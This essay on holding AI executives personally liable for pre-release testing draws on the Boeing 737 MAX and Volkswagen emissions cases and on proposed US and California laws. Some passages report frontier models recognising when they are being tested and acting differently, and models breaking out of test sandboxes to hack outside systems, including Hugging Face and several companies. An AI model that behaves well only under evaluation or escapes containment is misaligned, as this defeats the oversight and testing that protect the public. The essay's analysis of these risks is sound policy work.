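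The biggest weakness is that a truthful certificate can describe weak testing. A company could run two easy tests, report both results accurately and sign. Cohen and his colleagues found the same problem in accounting, and it is worse in AI, because accountants at least have detailed standards and independent auditors with a right to see the books. So lawmakers would still have to set some minimum tests or let a regulator reject an inadequate list of tests. Publishing the certificates would also help, since rivals and researchers would notice what was missing.

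In the Monday example, the chief executive could sign an honest certificate and still release the model that day. She would have to attach the early test result, state that nobody had finished checking the safeguards, and record that she had refused her head of safety's request for two more months. If someone then used the model to attack the hospital, the hospital's lawyers would have the certificate as a starting point for their case.

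## Who was punished when Boeing and Volkswagen deceived their regulators?

A certificate is useful only if the executive who signs it tells the truth. Boeing needed a regulator's approval to sell its 737 MAX airliner, and Volkswagen needed approval to sell its diesel cars. Employees of both companies gave regulators false or incomplete information about how the products behaved. AI companies in the United States can generally release a model without approval, so they may have no regulator to deceive. But they do tell governments and the public about their tests, and the two cases help show which executives would be punished if a company lied about them.

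### What Boeing left out

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically push the nose down if a sensor suggested that the plane might stall. Boeing did not tell airlines or pilots about MCAS, according to OPB (2025).

In the original design, MCAS worked only in sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, such as those just after take-off. The change mattered to a group in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides how much extra training pilots need for a new version of a plane. Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to need only a short computer course, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1m off each plane if the FAA required simulator training.

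Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, dealt with that group. In November 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS worked at low speed. He told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", but he didn't correct what he had told them. Two months later he emailed the FAA about its training report: "Delete MCAS, recall we decided we weren't going to cover it". The FAA left MCAS out of it, and the U.S. Department of Justice quoted the email when it charged Boeing.

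In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed and killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, which did not carry passengers in the United States again for 21 months.

### Three deals with the company

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021, and agreed the same day to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept certain promises. The *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* required Boeing to pay $2.5bn, but $1.77bn was compensation for airlines and $500m was for the victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6m, Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

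The agreement blamed two technical pilots and said senior managers had not facilitated the misconduct. That may be true of the deception, but it is a narrow view of what went wrong. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) examines breakdowns in the company's leadership, organisation and culture.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in mid-air. That May the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper fraud-prevention programme. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second $243.6m fine, spend at least $455m on safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December.

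The next deal was more lenient. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing paid the second fine and promised the same spending, plus $444.5m more for the families, but did not have to plead guilty. Fortune reported that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025.

The families asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene. In March 2026 the court held that prosecutors had consulted them adequately and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). It also refused to consider their challenge to the 2021 agreement, because that agreement no longer bound anyone. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had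 called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it came too late. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

Boeing's two fines total $487.2m, which prosecutors described as the legal maximum. That is exactly twice what Boeing saved on training, so the fines alone would deter a company only if it thought it had at least an even chance of paying them. The crashes cost Boeing far more in other ways, including more than $20bn from the grounding. If its managers had foreseen that, they would surely have paid for the simulators. A bigger fine would not have helped much if they never expected a crash.

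The 2025 agreement does put Boeing's chief executive at a small personal risk. When the agreement's two-year term ends, the chief executive must certify that the company has met its compliance obligations, and could be guilty of lying to the government if the certification is false. But Boeing has replaced its chief executive twice since the crashes, so whoever signs will not be the person who was in charge when its pilots misled the FAA.

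### The pilot, the chief executive and the board

A grand jury indicted Forkner, and nobody else, for fraud in October 2021. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how they had changed MCAS. His message partly supported that argument, since someone who lies "unknowingly" has not committed fraud. Boeing's 2021 agreement also recorded that other employees had told different FAA officials about the expanded software. In March 2022 a jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted Forkner of all four charges it considered.

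The SEC brought a civil case against Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both crashes, over what he told investors after the crashes, not what Boeing had told the FAA before them. A month after the first crash, he approved a press release that emphasised pilot error and poor maintenance but did not mention that Boeing had already found a safety problem with MCAS and started to redesign it. After the second crash, he said there had been no slip or gap in the software's certification, although he knew of information that cast doubt on this.

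Muilenburg, Boeing's former chief executive, settled with the SEC in September 2022 for $1m without admitting or denying its findings, and Boeing paid $200m. His penalty was small compared with the roughly $62m in pay and pension benefits he had left the company with. The SEC accused him only of negligence, a lower standard than the intent to deceive that prosecutors had to prove against Forkner.

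Shareholders had more success against Boeing's directors. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let them proceed with a claim that the board had breached its duty of oversight. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for the safety of the company's planes, the directors did not regularly discuss safety, and managers had no set procedure for telling them about problems. After the first crash, the board allegedly treated it mainly as a public relations matter.

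The parties settled within two months for $237.5m, the largest sum that anyone recovered in a claim against individuals at Boeing. The directors' insurers paid all of it to Boeing, so the directors suffered only some lost time and embarrassment.

A second attempt failed in August 2026, when a Delaware court dismissed a lawsuit against current and former Boeing directors and officers over the panel that blew out in 2024 (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*). Crash victims' families can still sue the company, and that month a federal jury awarded $29m to the family of a UN worker (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

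### Cars that recognised a test

Volkswagen's deception was more deliberate. The company wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but it could not meet the limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, without making the cars more expensive or less pleasant to drive. Its engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed, how long it had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers in a laboratory.

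The software turned the pollution controls up when it detected a test and down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by fitting measuring equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen then gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after officials refused to approve its next models.

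Like Volkswagen's software, frontier models sometimes detect that they are being tested, but nobody is known to have built one to deceive its evaluators. Volkswagen's engineers could not have written that software by accident, so it was strong evidence that somebody meant to deceive regulators. But an AI model could behave better in tests than in use without anyone at the company intending it, so prosecutors would have to rely on evidence of what executives knew.

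### Two men in American prisons

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid more than $20bn there in penalties and compensation, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*. Worldwide, the scandal cost it more than €30bn, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025).

James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who helped develop the software that cheated emissions tests, pleaded guilty in 2016 and cooperated with prosecutors. But the judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, more than prosecutors had asked for, and fined him $200,000. Oliver Schmidt ran the Michigan office that dealt with American regulators. By the summer of 2015 he knew about the software, but he did not disclose it when he met a Californian official. The FBI arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017, on his way home from a holiday. He pleaded guilty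 and received seven years in prison and a $400,000 fine, although he had joined the scheme long after it began.

Schmidt said at his sentencing that he had followed a script approved by his managers. Most of those managers were in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. In 2018, American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, alleging that he had agreed in July 2015 to keep deceiving regulators. He has never appeared in an American court.

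### German trials until 2028

The highest-ranking person convicted so far is Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Audi, which Volkswagen owns. He was convicted for what he did after the scandal became public. In 2023 a Munich court found that by July 2016 he had realised that Audi's diesel cars in Europe might be rigged too, but he did not investigate properly or warn dealers, and he let sales continue until early 2018. Stadler confessed under a deal with the court, which gave him a 21-month suspended sentence and ordered him to pay €1.1m.

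In May 2025, after almost four years of hearings, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and another manager to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. The most senior of the four, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's management board, received the shortest sentence, 15 months. None of the convictions was final in November 2026, because appeals were pending.

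Winterkorn's own trial began in September 2024. He faced up to ten years in prison on charges including fraud and market manipulation, which he denied, according to Fortune. An accident interrupted the trial after a few days. In July 2025 the court "provisionally terminated" it because Winterkorn, then 78, was too ill, though it could resume if he recovered (The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025)). It had not resumed by November 2026.

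Winterkorn agreed in 2021 to pay Volkswagen €11.2m to settle its claims against him. The company's insurers paid about €270m on behalf of its former executives. In 2025 Germany's highest civil court ruled that the shareholders' approval of the settlement might be void, because Volkswagen had not let them ask about Winterkorn's and Stadler's assets.

A fifth criminal trial opened in Braunschweig on November 24, 2026, with six defendants, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). The court has scheduled hearings until the end of 2028, 13 years after the scandal broke. Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports that prosecutors dropped eight of the 11 defendants from the fourth trial in return for payments, and that a former head of Volkswagen's American business reportedly paid €48,500. Prosecutors have also opened 34 cases over suspected false testimony. Establishing who knew what is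 hard because many of the witnesses could face charges themselves.

### How far up the cases reached

The table measures time from the first crash for Boeing and from Volkswagen's public exposure in September 2015.

| Person | Result | Time taken | Evidence of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forkner, Boeing technical pilot | Acquittal | 3½ years | His messages, which were ambiguous |
| Muilenburg, Boeing chief executive | $1m civil settlement | 4 years | What he knew before he spoke to investors |
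| Liang, Volkswagen engineer | 40 months in prison | 2 years | His work on the software, and his guilty plea |
| Schmidt, Volkswagen compliance manager | Seven years in prison | 2 years | His dealings with regulators, and his guilty plea |
| Stadler, Audi chief executive | Suspended sentence and €1.1m | 8 years | His confession |
| Four Volkswagen managers | Two prison terms and two suspended sentences, under appeal | 10 years | Documents and colleagues' testimony |
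| Winterkorn, Volkswagen chief executive | No verdict | 11 years so far | Disputed |

No chief executive in either scandal has gone to prison after a conviction. Prosecutors won quickly against people who had worked on the deception or presented it to a regulator, especially when they pleaded guilty. Cases against more senior people took longer and tended to end in lighter penalties. This is partly luck, since Winterkorn fell ill and Schmidt was arrested on holiday in Florida. But it is also to be expected when a law requires proof of knowledge, because senior people write less of the code and send fewer of the emails.

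An AI executive who approves a release herself may be in a weaker legal position than Muilenburg. If she knowingly told a regulator that a model had passed a test it had failed, her case would resemble Schmidt's. If her staff had changed the model after the tests without telling her, her case would be more like Forkner's. A certificate naming the version tested would help a court tell the two situations apart.

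### Whether the testing improved

Boeing's approval process did improve in some ways. Before the 737 MAX could fly again, the FAA made Boeing change MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could not keep forcing the nose down. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid. Boeing set up a permanent safety committee on its board and made all its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the business units. The Justice Department listed these internal changes in January 2021, nine months before Forkner was indicted, so his prosecution cannot have caused them.

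The lawsuit against the directors is more likely to have changed something. In the settlement, Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or safety, and to appoint an ombudsman for employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. An engineer pressured to approve something unsafe could then report it to the ombudsman. The directors risked little of their own money, but the lawsuit gave shareholders a way to demand reforms.

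Whether Boeing's culture improved is less clear. A group of experts that reported to the FAA in 2024 found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety. According to JD Supra, Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 warned that assembling planes out of sequence could lead to the delivery of unsafe ones, but senior executives put more emphasis on keeping planes moving through the factory. They did this while the company was under threat of prosecution and, for part of the time, Forkner was too. The government says Boeing has made meaningful improvements since, including some under closer FAA supervision after the panel blew out.

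Volkswagen said in December 2015 that outsiders would check its emissions tests and that it would test randomly chosen cars on the road. Nobody had yet been convicted, but prosecutors were already investigating, so its executives may have feared for themselves as well as for the company. An American monitor supervised its reforms from 2017 to 2020.

Probably the biggest change for the whole industry was that, from 2017, the European Union required new types of car to pass emissions tests on real roads, which are much harder for software to recognise. Officials had been preparing these tests since before the scandal, and public anger helped to get them adopted. Road tests make cheating less useful whether or not carmakers fear prison. The equivalent for AI would be tests that models cannot easily distinguish from ordinary use.

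Stadler's case is a small but direct piece of evidence on deterrence. He let Audi keep selling suspect cars in Europe after Liang had pleaded guilty and while Schmidt was in an American jail, though it would be hard to find a clearer warning than those two cases. Other executives may have behaved better because of them, but those decisions would leave no court records.

Congress added one personal penalty after the 737 MAX crashes. A law passed in December 2020 lets the FAA fine supervisors at aircraft makers who interfere with employees doing certification work for the agency. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1m for violations that included an employee pressing a colleague who did this certification work to sign off on a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The FAA did not announce a penalty for the employee who applied the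 pressure.

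## Could personal liability make testing worse?

Rupert Stadler's conviction depended on when he realised that Audi's European cars might be rigged. An AI executive who reads about his case might investigate every warning promptly, or she might decide it is safer not to receive any. If knowing about a danger makes her guilty, a test that finds one creates evidence against her, which she can avoid by not ordering the test.

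### When a test becomes evidence

*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of blame for what AI systems do, notes that courts readily accept a company's own safety reports as proof that it knew about a danger or could have foreseen it. Policing its own staff can also expose a company to liability, as Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Monitoring deters some employees from breaking the law, so the company has fewer offences to answer for, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn about the rest.

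Arlen and Kraakman later illustrated the problem with a company that must pay a fixed fine for every offence the authorities detect. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities catch one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law but the authorities catch half of them, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring, and is better off not monitoring. Raising the fine widens the difference and gives the company even more reason not to monitor. Monitoring has exposed a company in practice too. The American government drew evidence against one investment firm, Princeton Newport, from the firm's own recordings of its traders' telephone calls.

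The same thing can happen to an executive under a law that punishes knowledge. In the earlier worked example, a chief executive who skipped the test had a 0.15% overall risk of punishment. Suppose testing cuts the chance of a disaster from 3% to 2%, but the written results raise the chance of punishment after one from 5% to 25%. Her overall risk more than triples, to 0.5%. Testing would make her safer only if it cut the chance of a disaster below 0.6%, and a longer sentence would not change that threshold.

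These figures are deliberately unfavourable to testing. A clean result would help her defence, and a bad one would let her fix the model before anyone got hurt. But tests of frontier models produce many ambiguous results, which are harder for her to deal with because she can't resolve them cheaply or ignore them safely.

Whether liability discourages testing also depends on the fault standard. Under negligence, an executive is at fault for failing to order an obvious test, so not knowing what it would have shown doesn't protect her. Product liability law already treats companies this way, by assuming that a seller knows what reasonable testing would have revealed. But a long prison sentence usually requires proof of knowledge or something close to it, so an executive facing that penalty can benefit from not having run the test.

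Arlen (2012) argues in *Corporate Criminal Liability* that deterring corporate crime generally requires criminal liability for both the company and the people who commit the offence.

### Wilful blindness

Courts can partly counter the avoidance of knowledge through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which lets them treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if she had known it. The US Supreme Court set out the test in 2011 in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.*, a patent dispute about deep fryers. A subsidiary of Global-Tech bought a fryer made by the French company SEB in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied it. The subsidiary then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's fryer.

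The Court required that the defendant both believe a fact is highly likely to be true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. It intentionally made this harder to prove than recklessness or negligence.

The chief executive in the Monday example might meet both requirements if, after hearing about the early cyberattack result, she told her staff to stop testing and keep the subject out of their emails. She might also meet them if she copied Global-Tech's trick by hiring an outside evaluator without mentioning that result. But an executive who severely underfunded the testing team before anyone suspected a particular danger would not be wilfully blind, even if she did it to avoid becoming suspicious.

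### What happened to cybersecurity reports

The best evidence that liability discourages written findings comes from cybersecurity. After a hack, companies often hire forensic investigators through a lawyer, hoping that attorney-client privilege, the rule that legal advice is confidential, will keep the findings out of court. The security firm CrowdStrike said outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

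In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited which of the client's staff could see the conclusions, and increasingly asked for no final report at all. One investigator described working with a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and did not understand what was going on.

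Lawyers became more cautious after a court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over its report on a 2019 theft of data about 100 million customers, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Some also tried to keep glaring weaknesses, such as items marked in red, out of risk assessments, according to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. This is the closest parallel to pre-release testing, because a risk assessment can find a weakness before an attacker does.

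Interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. These lawyers were also mostly protecting companies from lawsuits, so we can't infer from the study whether personal liability for executives would increase secrecy further.

In AI, the evidence is thinner:

- **Testing through lawyers.** Lawyers already recommend it. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* advises that privilege would probably cover adversarial testing if a lawyer directed it in order to give legal advice, though no court has directly ruled on this. It would be harder to claim for tests whose main purpose was to decide whether to release a product. How many AI companies follow the advice is unknown.
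- **Fewer written warnings.** This is a prediction based on cybersecurity.
- **Vaguer system cards.** This is also a prediction. A company gains some legal protection by disclosing less, since, as Kierans and colleagues argue, secrecy about testing makes liability harder to establish. But OpenAI was still publishing unflattering results in September 2026, more than a year after the Raines sued Altman. That could change if a court ever ordered him to pay.
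- **More use inside the company.** This is a prediction too. If liability began only at release, a company could keep a powerful model for its own staff and put off the legal risk.

The last possibility matters because models can be dangerous before release. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites METR's view that this makes testing shortly before release inadequate. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluator Apollo Research, told senators that the law should require evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

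### Break-ins that happened during tests

Several tests caused harm in 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems in four cases during testing, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. If executives were personally liable for such break-ins, they would have a reason to improve containment, but also a reason to order fewer difficult tests.

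Better containment can be fairly cheap. In Anthropic's four cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet (Anthropic, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", September 2026). An executive who feared prosecution would probably pay someone to check the connection before each test, but dropping the hardest tests would cost even less. If OpenAI had never let GPT-6 Astra attack a hardened browser, the company might not have realised how much protection the model needed.

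The executive's choice would probably depend on whether the law requires the tests and whether it holds her liable for every escape or only for careless containment. If the tests are optional and she is liable for every escape, she has good reason to drop them. If they are compulsory and she is liable only for carelessness, her safest course is to run them in a well-built sandbox. The company could still compensate victims in every case, so they would not have to prove that an executive was careless.

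A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley said the liability would cover reckless design, which is closer to punishing carelessness than to punishing every escape. Even so, lawyers might warn executives that any test with the safeguards off could later look reckless.

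### Doctors who order more tests

In medicine, the fear of lawsuits appears to produce more testing. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied a natural experiment in the American military's health system. The law barred active-duty patients from suing over negligent treatment at military hospitals, but their family members could sue, as could any patient the system sent to a civilian hospital.

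When the military closed a base hospital, its patients had to go elsewhere. Active-duty patients who moved to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue, while their families had always had that right. The economists compared how the two groups' treatment changed, using the same difference-in-differences method as the study of South Korea's law.

Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatients at military hospitals by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients' health. Much of the difference seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study. So liability probably leads doctors to order some tests that do little for patients, though the effect is modest and Frakes and Gruber call their evidence only suggestive. The study is also an imperfect guide to personal liability,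 because families who sue over treatment at a military hospital sue the government, not the doctor.

Arlen's theory predicts less checking and the medical study finds more, but they involve different incentives. A doctor gets into trouble for missing a disease that a standard test would have found, so ordering the test protects her. Under a law that punishes only knowledge, testing puts an executive at risk because it may reveal a problem. A negligence rule for AI would therefore give her incentives more like the doctor's. She might run every well-known benchmark, including some that no longer reveal anything, and neglect unfamiliar tests that no court would expect. Extra benchmarks are cheap compared with hospital scans, but they could use up experts' time when a company has only a few weeks to test a model.

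### Why aviation protects people who report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to pass the warning on.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. If the FAA discovers a violation by other means, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

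Safety specialists call the wider idea a "just culture", in which an organisation punishes gross negligence and deliberate violations but not honest mistakes that others with the same training might have made. Many of them oppose prosecutions after accidents, because investigators need witnesses to speak freely. In 2006 the Flight Safety Foundation and three other aviation groups issued a joint resolution against such prosecutions, with exceptions for sabotage and for wilful or especially reckless conduct.

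A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected those who did so promptly. Denmark's air traffic control company said reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Part of the increase came from the new duty to report, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer crashes, but controllers had clearly seen far more incidents than they had reported.

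An AI tester who notices that a sandbox is connected to the internet is in much the same position as one of those controllers. The chief executive who sets the release date is in a different position, and a just culture does not excuse overruling a clear warning. Lawmakers could protect the tester and still punish the executive. But a tester may hesitate to write a report that could send her boss to prison, even if it could not be used against the tester herself.

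### Would careful leaders leave, or companies move?

Critics also worry that personal liability would drive cautious people out of the top jobs and leave those jobs to people who enjoy risk. There is some evidence for this among company directors. In *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (2021), Naaraayanan and Nielsen found that India deterred people from serving as independent directors when it made those directors personally liable for corporate wrongdoing.

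Independent directors work part-time and have relatively little to gain from the job, so they have less reason to stay than the head of an AI company with billions of dollars in shares. A salaried head of safety is more like an independent director, and a law that exposed her to prison without giving her control over releases could make the job hard to fill. But Jan Leike and David Robinson both left OpenAI complaining about how it treated safety, and people like them might be more willing to stay if the law gave their warnings more weight.

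The evidence that companies would move abroad is weaker. At the hearing that Roll Call covered, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. That need makes the effect of liability important, but it does not show that liability would make American companies fall behind or leave. A country can also apply its rules to any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based, as the EU does. An executive might escape liability more easily than her company, since a country may refuse to extradite its own citizens, as Germany did with Volkswagen's managers.

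### Remedies

Each of these risks has a possible remedy, although some of the remedies create problems of their own.

| Risk | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Executives avoid tests that could incriminate them | A duty to test, including before internal use | Somebody must choose the tests |
| Staff stop writing down warnings | Protection for honest reports | Guilty people may report first to gain protection |
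| Lawyers control the findings | Confidentiality that does not depend on a lawyer, with compulsory disclosure of key evidence | Deciding what counts as key evidence |
| Executives suppress bad news | Whistleblower rights | Staff may still fear for their careers |
| Executives cover up mistakes | Harsher penalties for concealment than for error | It can reward ignorance |

Arlen and Kraakman would reduce a company's penalty, though not to zero, if it properly monitors for offences. If the reduction is large enough, monitoring costs the company less than not monitoring. This works well only if courts can tell what proper monitoring is. But Arlen and Kraakman think even a badly defined duty would produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

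For the executive in the example above, a duty to test would easily outweigh the danger of incriminating results. If inspectors caught 10% of the executives who skipped the test, the risk of punishment would be just over 10% for skipping it and 0.5% for running it. Testing would still be safer if inspectors caught only 1%, provided the two penalties were equally severe. The law could also treat a test with no written result as one that was never run, which would remove the advantage of keeping findings out of writing.

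Researchers have proposed several ways to protect honest reporting. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's system, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Trout's employer underwrites AI risks and would benefit from the data. Schwarcz and colleagues would keep investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer hired them, and in return require companies to disclose specific evidence.

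Outside testers need protection too, because a company could sue them or close their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a legal safe harbour in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes limiting it to testers who follow published rules and disclose their findings responsibly. It adds that companies could promise most of this protection by contract, without waiting for a law.

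Since January 2026, California has protected staff who assess the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. A chief executive who received a warning this way would find it hard to claim she didn't know about it.

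Penalties for concealment are attractive because an honest executive can easily avoid them. Prosecutors also find a cover-up easier to prove than careless management, as they did with Uber's Joe Sullivan. An older California law, which Arlen and Kraakman cite, makes managers personally liable for failing to report a serious hidden danger to the authorities, but only if they actually know of the danger and a government agency regulates it. An executive who never ordered a test would have nothing to report, so an AI version of the law would also need to punish executives for skipping tests.

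## What rules have been proposed for AI executives, and which would reach testing?

As of December 2026, no American law specifically punishes an AI executive for skipping a test, and none of the main bills in Congress would clearly do so. Two bills include prison sentences for individuals, but one covers hacking by AI agents and the other covers building forbidden kinds of AI. The proposals that would do the most for testing apply to companies rather than individuals.

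The bills also have little time left, because any that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing new bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Prison for hacking by AI agents

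On September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired a hearing on AI agents that break into computer systems. According to Roll Call, he argued that if a recklessly made product crashed an emergency room or shut down a bank, "the people who made it" should be responsible.

The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which currently requires proof that someone meant to get into a computer without permission. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the main terms. Someone who runs an agent would be liable if she knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits.

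It is unclear whether the bill would reach executives. According to 葉, Murphy said executives could go to jail if their products did damage. The headline of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the bill would force developers to "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time". A company cannot go to prison, so that threat only makes sense if it is aimed at people. But the reported terms cover operators and developers, and the developer of a frontier model is normally a company. Hawley's release, also carried by Targeted News Service, mentions only "AI agent operators and developers".

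Prosecutors could still charge an executive who took part in the company's offence, for example by ordering staff to remove a safeguard. Federal law already treats people who help commit a crime as guilty of it. But prosecutors would probably need a clause that makes officers liable for neglect to convict a chief executive who merely failed to ask about the safeguards.

The senators' descriptions of the fault standard also differ. Hawley first spoke of "reckless design", but "should have known" is closer to negligence, which would be a low standard for sending someone to prison.

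The lower standard is better for testing because a developer could not plead ignorance of its agent's hacking skills, though this would rarely matter with frontier models, which developers already know can hack. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, so companies would have good reason to test their sandboxes and filters and to keep the results. But the bill would not encourage tests for help with biological weapons, or for the sycophancy that OpenAI missed in GPT-4o. It also applies only after an agent has hacked or tried to hack something.

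Witnesses at the hearing proposed other measures. According to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious injury or death. Victims would then not have to argue over whether the safeguards were reasonable. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to safety research.

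Hobbhahn's proposal includes no prison terms, but it might do more for testing than Hawley's bill because an outsider working alongside the testers would probably notice a cancelled test. That would make even a modest penalty more effective.

Graham wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, while LaCasse described a plan to introduce it.

### Prison for building superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much harsher. According to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

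The offence has little to do with testing. A company would commit it by building a forbidden system, even if a year of tests found nothing wrong, but not by releasing a permitted model untested. This makes sense if, like the bill's supporters, you doubt that any available test could show a superintelligent system to be safe.

The ban could discourage tests for the precursor traits, because a positive result would incriminate the executive who ordered them. A ban would therefore need to require testing or let inspectors run the tests.

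Reason objects that the bill would criminalize people who build the AI systems already on sale. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to defend, but it would also punish a kind of research no matter how carefully a company tested the results.

### Why California dropped the perjury clause

California came closer to penalizing executives personally over testing. The first drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, required developers of the largest models to certify every year that they had complied with its safety rules. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign under penalty of perjury, which is punishable in California by up to four years in prison.

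Critics, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their software. Wiener correctly replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. But the early drafts also expected developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, and an executive could understandably worry about swearing to such a judgement.

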